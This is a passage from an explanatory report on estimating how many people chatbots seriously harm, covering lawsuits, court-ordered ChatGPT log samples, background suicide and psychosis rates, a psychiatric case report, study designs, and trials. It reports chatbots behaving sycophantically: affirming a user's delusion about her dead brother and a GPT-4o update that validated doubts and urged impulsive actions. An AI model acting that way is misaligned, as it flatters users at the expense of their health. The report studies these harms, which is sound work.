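Dividing the 23 lawsuits by the number of ChatGPT users would not give a rate of harm either, since most harmed people never sue.

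### How cases reach a court

A harmed person or a surviving relative first has to find a lawyer who will take the case. Edelson PC works on contingency, so clients pay nothing unless they win. This lets people sue who could not otherwise afford a lawyer, but the firm bears the cost of a losing case. Firms that work this way have good reason to prefer cases with clear written evidence and severe injuries, which bring higher damages.

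The first eight cases fit this pattern. Five (63%) concern a user who died, whereas 4% of the second-hand reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed described a suicide. The gap suggests that the legal system, like the news, selects strongly for fatal cases, though neither figure is the true share of deaths among harmed users.

Lawyers also look for cases that resemble each other, because a court will coordinate only those with common questions. The petition stressed that all eight involved the same product "and even version". Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* describes the coordinated suits as arising from GPT-4o. The model may well have been more dangerous than others, but its presence in every case is weak evidence of that, because lawyers building a case against GPT-4o would have had little reason to include someone who used a different model.

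The same lawyers also wrote many of the suits. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California before October, and many of these are in the coordinated proceeding. If the complaints describe similar patterns of manipulation, one reason may be that the same lawyers interviewed the plaintiffs and chose which details to include. The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI on 14 October filed separately, but they share outside lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, so their suits are closer to one piece of evidence than to eight.

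Time limits on suing exclude other cases. California generally gives people two years to sue over an injury or a wrongful death. The family of someone who died in early 2023 would usually have run out of time before August 2025, when the Raines filed their suit and many people first heard that such a claim was possible. Families of people who died recently may not have found a lawyer yet. A chart of lawsuits by date of death would therefore show few deaths in the early years and few in recent months, whatever the real trend.

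A family can use discovery to demand the provider's records only after filing a complaint, and a convincing complaint usually quotes the user's conversations with the AI. Deleted chats and locked accounts can therefore keep cases out of court, and they also keep logs from researchers.

Settlements can end a case before its evidence becomes public. Character.AI and Google, for example, agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' suits over Character.AI's chatbots. A company has most reason to settle when it expects the documents to embarrass it, so the files that become public may be milder than those that stay private. They may also be more damaging than the private ones, because plaintiffs' lawyers try to file the most damaging documents they have.

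Even a verdict provides little evidence of how common a harm is. In *KGM v. Meta*, a jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube to a single plaintiff. The jury had to decide whether the companies were liable for that plaintiff's injuries, not how many other users had similar ones.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The largest disclosure of chatbot data so far came from copyright lawsuits rather than injury cases. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI in New York for training its models on their articles. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduces their work. Because this meant measuring a rate, the dispute was mainly about how to sample the logs.

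OpenAI keeps tens of billions of conversations in compressed storage. In a court memorandum, OpenAI (2025) explains that it could not search them without decompressing them first, and that it and the publishers therefore agreed to use a sample to draw conclusions about the whole. The publishers first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and eventually accepted 20 million. Each conversation can contain many prompts and replies.

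OpenAI told its users that these were randomly sampled consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. They do not include conversations from its business and education products, or from the API, which lets other companies build on its models. According to the memorandum, the publishers picked the conversations from a list of metadata, such as dates, OpenAI had given them. The sample can represent consumer conversations from those two years if the publishers picked at random, but an analyst would have to reweight it if they favoured certain dates.

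In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the 20 million conversations and hand over only those related to the publishers' work. The publishers had estimated that such conversations made up between 0.001% and 0.006% of the total, which would be 200 to 1,200 in the sample. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang instead ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, after removing identifying details.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, he reasoned that conversations unrelated to the publishers' articles could still matter to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair, and that no rule required the court to choose the least intrusive method. He also found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order gave users enough protection.

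The same choice between a full sample and search results would arise in a study of harm. Suppose OpenAI searched the 20 million conversations for words related to suicide and handed over 10,000 matches, and experts judged that 1,000 of them showed real intent. The search's precision would be 10%, but this would not be the prevalence of suicidal intent. The prevalence would be at least 0.005% (1,000 out of 20 million), and could be higher because the search would miss someone who wrote "I just want everything to stop." Experts would need the full sample to check some of the conversations that didn't match and estimate how many cases the search had missed.

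A sample of this size would contain many cases unless the harm was extremely rare. The last column gives the margin of error from chance alone, assuming no mistakes in identifying cases.

| Assumed share of conversations | Expected cases in 20 million | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.076% (severe reality distortion potential on Claude.ai) | 15,200 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 200 | 14% |
| 1 in 1 million | 20 | 44% |
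| 1 in 10 million | 2 | Too few cases for a useful estimate |

The sample would remove selection bias from the estimate but not classification error. With 99.9% specificity, a classifier would produce a hundred false alarms for every real case in the second row.

Researchers cannot use the logs to measure rare harms, because the protective order restricts them to the litigation. That restriction is unlikely to change, because removing names does not make the conversations safe to share. OpenAI says its process removes names, contact details and identifying numbers but leaves in what people wrote about their finances, immigration status or other private matters.

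The sample would also be poorly suited to a study of harm. Like Anthropic's sample from Claude.ai, it consists of separate conversations, so an analyst could not follow someone like Person B from week to week. It ends too early as well, in November 2024, only six months after the release of GPT-4o and five months before Adam Raine died.

In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). In July the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for allegedly misrepresenting for two years how well it could search its logs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026). They based the request on an employee's testimony, most of which is redacted. If they are right, OpenAI could also have searched its logs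 for signs of harm more easily than its court filings implied.

The order may matter more as a precedent. Plaintiffs in the California proceeding could also ask for a random sample, and sampling users with their complete histories would be far more informative than sampling single conversations. A few thousand users would be enough to estimate, for example, how often ChatGPT claims to be sentient to people who have not sued. Such a sample would raise greater privacy concerns, since a person is much easier to identify from their whole history than from one conversation.

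### A company's own survey

Litigation against Meta, which owns Instagram, shows that a company's internal research can add to the evidence on harms. When a group of US states sued Meta in October 2023, the public version of their complaint was heavily redacted. A fuller version released the following month described a 2021 survey, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, which asked more than 200,000 Instagram users about bad experiences on the app in the previous seven days. About 28% reported witnessing bullying and about 8% reported being bullied. Among users aged 13 to 15, 13% reported receiving unwanted sexual advances.

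Meta publicly estimated that 0.05% to 0.06% of Instagram views in the third quarter of 2021 were of content that broke its rules on bullying and harassment. The states argued that Meta had misled the public by publishing this low figure and keeping much higher ones private.

One figure is a share of views and the other is a share of people over a week, so they contradict each other less than they appear to. If each view independently had a 0.055% chance of showing bullying, someone who viewed 600 posts in a week would have a 28% chance of seeing it at least once. (The 600 is an assumption chosen to make the two figures match.) The survey also covered private messages and behaviour that users considered bullying but Meta's rules allowed. Still, a parent who wanted to know what a child was likely to encounter in a week would have learned much more from the survey than from the share of views.

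Users chose whether to answer the survey, and those with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. The answers also describe experiences rather than lasting injuries. But Instagram asked the same questions of users who had complained and users who had not, and a collection of lawsuits cannot provide that comparison.

OpenAI or another chatbot provider could run a similar survey, asking a random sample of users whether a chatbot had recently encouraged them to do things like stop taking medication or avoid their family. The state lawsuits against OpenAI may reveal whether any provider has already done this. Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the claims in these lawsuits resemble those against Meta, and the states have reason to demand company-wide data because the claims concern what OpenAI told all its customers. A survey sent through the app would still miss the worst outcomes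 because people who have died or are in hospital cannot answer it.

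## Telling harm caused by AI from harm that would have happened anyway

Even a complete list of users who fell ill or died would not show how many of them a chatbot had harmed. To know whether the chatbot made Person B ill, his doctors would have to know what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). He might have stayed well, fallen ill a year later, or fallen ill in the same week with a delusion about his neighbours instead of physics.

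Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person without the AI system, so researchers compare groups. For a group, attributable harm is the number of cases observed minus the number expected without the system. If 300 of a million users fall ill in a year, and 200 of the same people would have fallen ill without the chatbot, the attributable harm is 100 cases. The subtraction doesn't show which 100 people these are. It also misses people who would have fallen ill that year anyway, but whom the chatbot made ill sooner or more severely.

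### How many cases to expect by coincidence

Among hundreds of millions of users, many will die or fall ill for reasons unrelated to the product. The global suicide rate in 2021 was 8.9 per 100,000 people (UN News, 2025). At that rate, about 71,200 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in October 2025 would die by suicide in a year, or 195 a day.

*International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) combined 44 estimates from before chatbots were common into a rate of 26.6 new cases of psychosis per 100,000 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year). At that rate, 800 million users would have about 213,000 first episodes a year.

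| Rate applied to all users | Per 100,000 a year | Expected cases a year among 800 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide, global | 8.9 | 71,200 |
| Suicide, Eastern Mediterranean | 4.0 | 32,000 |
| Suicide, Africa | 11.5 | 92,000 |
| First psychotic episode, combined estimate | 26.6 | 212,800 |
| First psychotic episode, lowest estimate (Santiago, Spain) | 6.3 | 50,400 |
| First psychotic episode, highest estimate (United States) | 90.0 | 720,000 |
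| First psychotic episode, ages 18 to 24 | 44.2 | 353,600 |
| First psychotic episode, ages 60 to 64 | 5.5 | 44,000 |

The last two rows come from a single multinational study and show the effect of age. A chatbot popular with students would have eight times as many coincidental first episodes among its users as one popular with people in their early sixties.

Users' health can raise or lower the expected number of suicides. People too ill to use a phone are missing from the user base, which lowers the number, while people who turn to chatbots in despair raise it. If a tenth of users had five times the ordinary risk of suicide, the expected number would rise from 71,200 to about 99,700.

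The published background rates are uncertain. The World Health Organization estimates suicide rates for 183 countries, but according to its *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*, only 86 of them have good enough death records to calculate the rate directly. The other 97 account for about 61% of the world's suicides. For psychotic disorders that are not part of a mood disorder, Jongsma and colleagues found that rates from studies using population registers were almost ten times as high as rates from studies that counted people when they first contacted a service. A researcher who counted ill chatbot users in a register and took the background rate from a first-contact study could find a large excess even if chatbots caused none of the cases.

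Background rates also change over time. In two south London boroughs, the incidence of psychosis rose from 49.4 to 63.1 per 100,000 in about ten years, according to *Change in incidence rates for psychosis in different ethnic groups*. The later figure dates from 2010 to 2012, a decade before ChatGPT. Many people would attribute the same rise to chatbots if it happened today.

Changes in the overall suicide rate could easily hide a real effect. If ChatGPT caused 1,000 additional suicides a year among 800 million users, their suicide rate would rise by 0.125 per 100,000. The global age-adjusted rate fell by almost as much between 2019 and 2021, from 9.0 to 8.9, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025).

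Most coincidental deaths would follow conversations about recipes or homework, so these totals understate how suspicious a death is when it follows weeks of talk about suicide. But people who talk about suicide also have a much higher background death rate. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million of 800 million people. If 1% of them (an invented figure) would die within a year with or without a chatbot, 12,000 deaths would follow such conversations by coincidence.

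### A woman who looked for her dead brother

One of the first detailed case reports in the medical literature shows how hard it is to establish the cause in a single patient. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, describe a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis or mania. She began using GPT-4o after a shift that left her 36 hours short of sleep. Among other things, she asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

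She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot to "unlock" information about her brother. It warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it told her, "You're not crazy." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that she could communicate with him.

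The psychiatrist Karthik Sarma describes three possible links between chatbots and psychosis in an interview with López González for *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

- Heavy use may be a symptom. Sarma has a patient who takes many showers when becoming manic, but the showers don't cause the mania. The woman had already lost a lot of sleep when she opened the chatbot, so her search for her brother may have been the first sign of an illness that had already begun.
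- The chatbot may be a trigger, making someone ill who would otherwise have stayed well. She had never been psychotic before, and her conviction grew during the conversation.
- The chatbot may be an aggravator, making an illness start sooner or become worse in someone already predisposed to it. She brought the idea of a digital brother to the chatbot, which then supplied details and reassurance.

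The log fits the third possibility best, but it doesn't rule out the second, because without the reassurance her idea might have remained a hope. Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot clearly helped the delusions form. They also list an existing mood disorder, a prescribed stimulant, lack of sleep and a tendency towards magical thinking as confounders. A neuropsychiatrist not involved in her care told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause.

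Sleep loss is especially hard to adjust for. Her job kept her awake the first night, so that night's sleep loss is a confounder. The chatbot may have kept her awake the second night, in which case that sleep loss was one of the ways it harmed her, and adjusting for both nights would remove part of the chatbot's effect from the estimate.

Her relapse doesn't establish whether ChatGPT caused her delusions either. When doctors suspect that a drug is causing a problem, they check whether the problem stops when the patient stops taking the drug and returns when the patient starts again. Her delusions cleared up in hospital and returned three months later, after she had gone back to ChatGPT. But by then her psychiatrist had also stopped her antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she had slept badly while travelling. She was now using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and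 the new delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues see this as support for the view that ChatGPT's role was coincidental.

Timestamps in a chat log can show whether the user or the chatbot first mentioned an idea, whether the chatbot's reassurance came before or after the user's certainty, and which hours of the night the user was awake. They can't show when the illness began. In the *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study*, half of the patients had been psychotic for at least eight weeks before treatment, and the first episodes at Vanderbilt probably involved a similar delay. The log also can't show whether a user stayed up because of the chatbot or opened it because they couldn't sleep.

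A study planned by UCSF and Stanford could fill some of these gaps by comparing patients' chat logs with their treatment records. Even together, the logs and records would not show what would have happened without the chatbot. The dispute over Adam Raine's earlier risk factors is about the same question.

### Reverse causation, confounding and prevented harm

Surveys have linked frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, but as Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) note in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, the direction of the link is unclear. Depression may lead people to talk to chatbots more. Such reverse causation is a particular problem with psychosis and mania, which can keep people awake with an urgent idea at night, when they may have only a chatbot to tell.

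Confounding can produce the same pattern even if heavy use and harm don't cause each other. In an invented population of a million users, 10% are vulnerable, perhaps because of earlier illness or isolation. Each year 20 in 10,000 vulnerable people come to serious harm, compared with one in 10,000 of the others. The chatbot has no effect on anyone, but half of the vulnerable people use it heavily and only a tenth of the others do.

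| | Heavy users: harmed / all | Light users: harmed / all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerable | 100 / 50,000 | 100 / 50,000 |
| Others | 9 / 90,000 | 81 / 810,000 |
| Everyone | 109 / 140,000 | 181 / 860,000 |
| Harmed per 10,000 | 7.8 | 2.1 |

Heavy users come to harm 3.7 times as often as light users. The difference disappears if the analyst compares vulnerable people only with each other, but that requires knowing who is vulnerable. Records of past diagnoses would miss vulnerable people who had never seen a doctor, so some of the difference would remain even though AI use did not cause it.

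Chatbots may also prevent harm, for example by persuading someone to call a crisis line. Suppose that in one year a chatbot caused 1,000 suicides and prevented 3,000. Its net effect would be 2,000 fewer deaths, yet incident databases and courts could record only people who died. The prevented deaths would leave no case to report. Reversing the two numbers would give a net increase of 2,000, so a count of bad outcomes can't establish even whether the net effect is good or bad. (A favourable net effect would not excuse the 1,000 deaths if a safer design could have avoided them.)

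### Studies that compare people

A cohort study follows users and non-users, or heavy and light users, and counts who later comes to harm. Because it measures use first, it can reduce reverse causation, but it needs a very large sample. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the background rates above, 439 people would have about 0.12 first psychotic episodes and 0.04 suicides in a year. The study was designed to measure well-being, for which 439 people can be enough. Losing 63% of the participants would also be a serious problem for measuring severe harm, because the worst cases could be among those lost.

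Case-control studies compare harmed people with similar unharmed ones, and are far more efficient for rare harms. If 30% of unharmed people were heavy AI users, about 140 cases and 140 controls would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of harm. To limit reverse causation, researchers would have to measure AI use in the period before the first symptoms, not before the first hospital visit, and relatives may remember poorly when symptoms began.

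Two other designs compare people with themselves, which removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as genes or childhood. In a case-crossover study, researchers check whether people used the chatbot more heavily than usual just before the harm. Suppose 100 patients each had a psychotic episode, and researchers compare the week before it with a week two months earlier. If 40 patients used the chatbot heavily only in the later week and 10 only in the earlier one, the odds ratio is 40 divided by 10, or 4. The other 50 patients don't affect the ratio because they used the chatbot heavily in both weeks or in neither.

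This design does not remove confounders that change from week to week. The UCSF patient's heavy chatbot use and her sleep loss both came just before her illness, so the comparison would attribute the effect of both to the chatbot. The design is also very vulnerable to reverse causation if early symptoms increase chatbot use. If chatbot use is growing across the whole population, later weeks will show heavier use even among people who never fall ill.

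A self-controlled case series follows each person over a long period and compares the rate of harm during exposed and unexposed time. If 60 patients each had three months of heavy chatbot use and nine months of light use, with 30 hospital admissions during heavy use and 30 during light use, the admission rate would be three times as high during heavy use (30 per 180 person-months versus 30 per 540). The standard method assumes that the harm doesn't affect later exposure or end the observation period. A hospital stay may violate the first assumption by interrupting chatbot use. Suicide violates both, so the method is unsuitable for studying it.

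### The product changes of April 2025

When a provider changes a product for everyone at once, users don't choose who receives the change. An interrupted time series measures the harm repeatedly before and after such a change. In its simplest form, the rate at time t is:

rate = a + b × t + c × after + d × after × (t − T)

Here T is the date of the change, and "after" is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. The starting level is a, the earlier trend is b, the sudden jump is c and the change in trend is d. The method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the change.

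ChatGPT changed twice in April 2025. On 10 April it began to draw on all of a user's past conversations, not only the details it had saved, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. On 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive announced the next day that free users no longer had the update and that paying users would lose it later that day.

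ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At the global suicide rate, about 490 of them would have died by suicide in four days, and that number would vary by about 43 in either direction by chance. Even with a perfect record of users' deaths, which nobody has, the update would have had to increase suicides by about 9% for the effect to stand out from chance variation. An increase in psychosis would be even harder to detect, because people seek treatment at very different times after falling ill.

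Signs of distress in conversations are much more common and would appear at once, so OpenAI could check whether they jumped. A rise on 25 April followed by a fall after 29 April would be good evidence that the update caused it, but if the rise continued into May, there would be several other possible explanations.

- The new memory feature had arrived 15 days earlier, and its effects could take weeks to build up.
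- Press coverage began soon afterwards. The earliest of the news stories about delusions that Pierre and colleagues cite appeared in Rolling Stone on 4 May, and such stories could prompt people to discuss or report similar experiences.
- The number of users was growing, and new users may differ from old ones.
- Other changes to the model may have mattered more. ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had already had five major updates since its launch, as Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, pointed out.

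The withdrawal also restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, which may itself have been sycophantic, so comparing the two versions could underestimate the harm done by sycophancy in general.

The memory feature offers a better comparison because it reached some users before others. It first went to paying users outside the UK and the European Economic Area, among other exceptions, according to Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade* (2025). Free users began to receive it 54 days later, on 3 June, according to Willison (2025).

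Suppose the share of paying users with signs of psychosis rose from 0.060% to 0.075% after 10 April, while the share of free users rose from 0.050% to 0.055%. Subtracting the second rise from the first leaves 0.010 percentage points as the estimated effect of memory. This difference-in-differences estimate assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without memory.

That assumption is doubtful after 25 April. The sycophantic update reached both groups, but may have affected paying users more because they used ChatGPT more heavily. Paying users in the UK would be a better comparison group than free users elsewhere. Analysts should also count everyone who was offered memory, including those who switched it off, because they may differ from people who kept it on. The strongest design would have been for OpenAI to randomize who received memory first.

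### Randomised trials of chatbot use

Random assignment makes groups similar on average in every respect, including those nobody has measured. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large trial of ChatGPT and wellbeing, run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

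In a four-week chatbot trial, participants who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more. This was the trial's most alarming result, but participants chose how long to talk, so it did not come from a randomised comparison. Loneliness fell slightly over the trial, but there was no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain the decrease. The preregistered questions in OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), show that the trial was designed to compare types of chatbot and conversation with each other. Participants also used the chatbot for only 5.3 minutes a day on average.

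Later trials tested other features of chatbots. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered a model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder. Ibrahim and colleagues varied how much the chatbot affirmed its users' views. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested personalisation. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a trial comparing a companion chatbot with word games. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI. Some of the results below are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ from one another.

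| Trial | People | Length | Groups compared | Main results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Text or voice; three types of conversation | At equal use, voice users slightly less lonely than text users |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Warm or cold; emotional or political topics; memory or none | No effect of warmth or memory on emotional or social health; emotional topics 0.06 SD worse for emotional health than political ones |
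| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging or no chatbot | Satisfaction with social life 5.51 out of 7 with sycophantic chatbot, 5.70 with neutral one; no difference in mood |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | 5 days | Memory, profile from a survey, or neither | Several changes came mainly from repeated use, not personalisation |
| Companion or word games | 183 | 3 weeks | Companion chatbot or word games | No overall effect on social health or loneliness |
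| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks | No AI for 14 days or for one day | Loneliness 0.10 SD lower after longer break; no effect on emotional state or general wellbeing |

The last trial is the most direct test of whether existing users would be better off without AI. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the break ended, at 0.16 SD. But 26% of the control group dropped out, compared with 14% of those who gave up AI for two weeks, and participants knew which group they were in. Zhao and colleagues had also planned the trial to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times the one they found. When a trial is too small to detect an effect reliably, statistically significant results tend to be exaggerated.

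Given these trials, a large average effect on mood or wellbeing over a few weeks is unlikely. The trials are much less informative about people like Person B, partly because of who took part. For example, Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would exclude anyone who believed a chatbot was the only way to reach a dead brother. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they studied the general population and that vulnerable users may come to explicit harm.

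### Why trials miss the tail

The number of people needed in each group to detect a change in risk from p₁ to p₂ is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If a chatbot doubled the risk of a severe harm from 1 to 2 in 10,000, n would be about 235,000 per group, or 470,000 people in total. The researchers would expect about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other. If each participant received $100, as in the MIT trial, payments alone would cost $47 million.

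The six trials in the table had about 6,200 participants in total. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, we would expect fewer than one of them to be harmed. A short trial needs even more participants because fewer cases occur during it. At the combined incidence that Jongsma and colleagues found, about two people in 100,000 would have a first psychotic episode in four weeks, so a four-week trial would need about 1.15 million people per group to detect a doubling.

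Finding no severe cases in a small trial is therefore only weak evidence that such cases are rare. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button for reporting harm, and the 1,996 people who used the chatbot pressed it only for technical problems. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a risk of up to 0.15%, or 1.2 million people among 800 million. Average scores can also miss rare harm. If one participant in 1,000 got worse by three standard deviations and nobody else changed, the average would move by 0.003 SD. The confidence interval for the effect of warmth on emotional health extended about 17 times that far on either side of the estimate.

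Providers do have enough users. A trial with 470,000 people would involve about 0.05% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, and OpenAI already runs live experiments that compare versions of its models. But it lacks a record of which users later go to hospital or die. It could ask participants for permission to link their accounts to health records, though those who agreed would not be typical users. Giving people a version that the company believed to be dangerous would also be unethical, but testing a new safeguard that might help avoids that objection.

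### Milder outcomes and simulated users

Researchers can also study milder outcomes that are common enough to measure in an ordinary trial. A trial with about 430 people per group could detect a doubling, from 5% to 10%, in the share of participants who lost sleep or became convinced of an implausible idea. But it is hard to know what a change in the milder outcome implies for the severe one.

Suppose that vulnerability follows a normal distribution and that the most vulnerable person in every 10,000 comes to severe harm. If a chatbot made everyone 0.10 standard deviations more vulnerable, the number harmed would rise from 1 to about 1.5 in 10,000, so a barely noticeable average effect would produce nearly 50% more severe cases. But this calculation assumes that the chatbot affects everyone equally. It might instead slightly help most people and badly harm a few, in which case the average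 would show a benefit even though severe harm had increased.

The choice of outcome matters too. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. That is a large effect on a common outcome, but nobody has shown that people with this pattern are more likely to become psychotic or suicidal. A long-term study would have to establish that link before researchers could use the pattern as a proxy for severe harm.

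Simulated users, which are language models that play the part of people in distress, avoid the ethical problem and the cost. Researchers can run millions of conversations, change one feature of the chatbot at a time and count how often it endorses a delusion. This can show that a new version behaves worse, but it can't measure the harm to real people, such as lost sleep or hospital admissions.

A model's behaviour can change greatly without a matching change in users' outcomes. In automated tests by Kirk and colleagues, their model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. In the four-week trial that followed, which used a somewhat narrower range of settings, average emotional health was the same among people who talked to warm versions as among those who talked to cold ones.

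## Combining incomplete sources into a bounded estimate

None of the sources described so far can show how many people chatbots have seriously harmed, but together they can put limits on the number. An analyst first has to state what each source measures.

| Source | Unit | Period | Denominator | Stage of harm recorded | Likely error if read as a count of people harmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
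| ChatGPT traffic | User | One week | All weekly users | Signs of distress | Either way: includes illness the chatbot did not cause, misses harm that leaves no sign |
| Claude.ai traffic | Conversation | Eight days | 1.5 million sampled conversations | The AI's responses | Either way: a bad reply may do no harm, and slow harm may involve no single bad conversation |
| Stanford transcripts | Message | Varies by donor | None | Signs and responses | Far too low; a few heavy users dominate |
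| Human Line Project reports | Report on one person | August 2025 to February 2026 | None | Outcomes | Far too low; severe cases overrepresented |
| Danish psychiatric notes | Patient | 33 months | 53,974 patients | Outcomes with a suspected link to chatbots | Too low, because few notes mention chatbots |
| Vanderbilt notes | Patient | 40 months | 215,712 patients | Outcomes with a suspected link to chatbots | Too low, for the same reason |
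| AI Incident Database | Event | Open-ended | None | Publicised outcomes | Far too low; deaths overrepresented |
| California lawsuits | Lawsuit | About a year | None | Alleged attributable harm | Far too low; deaths overrepresented |

OpenAI's figure for weekly ChatGPT users with signs of psychosis or mania and the Danish figure for harmed patients are both 0.07%, but the table helps explain why they do not confirm each other. The Danish cases accumulated over 145 weeks. If each of the 38 patients had been affected for eight weeks, only about two would have been affected in an average week, or 0.004% of patients. The Danish figure also covers every kind of psychiatric harm, while OpenAI's includes people whose illness had nothing to do with a chatbot, whom the Danish raters tried to exclude.

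### Estimating unseen cases from the overlap between lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Epidemiologists apply the same idea, called capture-recapture, to lists of patients. If n₁ people are on one list, n₂ are on another and m are on both, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose a city's clinics list 60 people whose illness involved a chatbot, a crisis line lists 40, and 12 people are on both lists. The clinics therefore saw 30% of the crisis line's cases. If they also saw 30% of all cases, the total is 60 / 0.3, or 200. The two lists contain 88 different people, so 112 would be on neither. Because the overlap is small, chance alone gives a 95% range of roughly 120 to 265 for the total.

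The calculation depends on matching people correctly. If half of the 12 gave the crisis line a false name, the analyst would find only six matches and estimate 400 cases. Anonymised reports, like those from the Human Line Project, would be very hard to match with any other list.

The method also assumes that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. News reports and lawsuits violate this assumption, because journalists write about lawsuits and families find lawyers after reading the news. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, of which newspapers cover 40 and lawyers take 50. If the two lists were independent, about two cases would be on both, and the formula would give the correct total. If the links between them raised the overlap to 20, the estimate would be 100, a tenth of the true number.

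Two lists can produce the same error even if neither supplies cases to the other, as long as the same kind of case is more likely to reach both. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 people died, that each death had a 50% chance of reaching each list, and that every other case had a 1% chance. Each list would contain about 20 people, about five would be on both, and the estimate would be about 80. Analysing the deaths separately would correctly give 20 (10 × 10 / 5). But the lists would probably share none of the other 980 cases, and the formula gives no estimate without any overlap.

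An estimate from lists that overlap more than independent lists would is still useful as a minimum. With a third list, an analyst can estimate how strongly the lists in each pair depend on each other, but has to assume that no dependence involves all three at once. Clinical records, a survey of randomly chosen people and a provider's flagged accounts would make a much better set than newspapers, lawsuits and incident databases, which all draw on the same publicity.

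### Dividing by the share that a source catches

The earlier correction of the Danish and Vanderbilt counts used the multiplier method, which divides the number of recorded cases by the share of all cases that the records capture. The method needs only one list, and a survey can supply the share. If 30% of affected people in the invented city said in a survey that they had gone to a clinic, dividing the clinics' 60 cases by 0.3 would again give an estimate of 200.

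Borrowing the share from another population is riskier. Applying McBain and colleagues' 16% to the Danish patients would mean assuming that adults with delusions confide in psychiatrists as often as sad teenagers do in their parents.

Dividing a count by a best guess of an uncertain share can make the expected number of cases look much too small. Suppose the share of Danish cases that appear in the notes is equally likely to be 5% or 35%. Dividing 38 by the average share, 20%, gives 190 patients. But dividing by 5% gives 760 and dividing by 35% gives 109, which average about 430. It is safer to report both the low and high estimates.

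### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski has argued since around 1990 that analysts should first work out what the data imply without any assumptions about the missing part. For the Danish patients, this means splitting the total in two:

share harmed = (share with notes on chatbots × harmed share of these) + (share without such notes × harmed share of these)

The last term could be anything from 0% to 100%. Assuming the raters' verdicts on the 126 patients with relevant notes are correct, the table shows how the bounds narrow as the analyst adds further assumptions.

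| Assumption, added to those above it | Lower bound | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None about patients whose notes omit chatbots | 0.07% | 99.8% |
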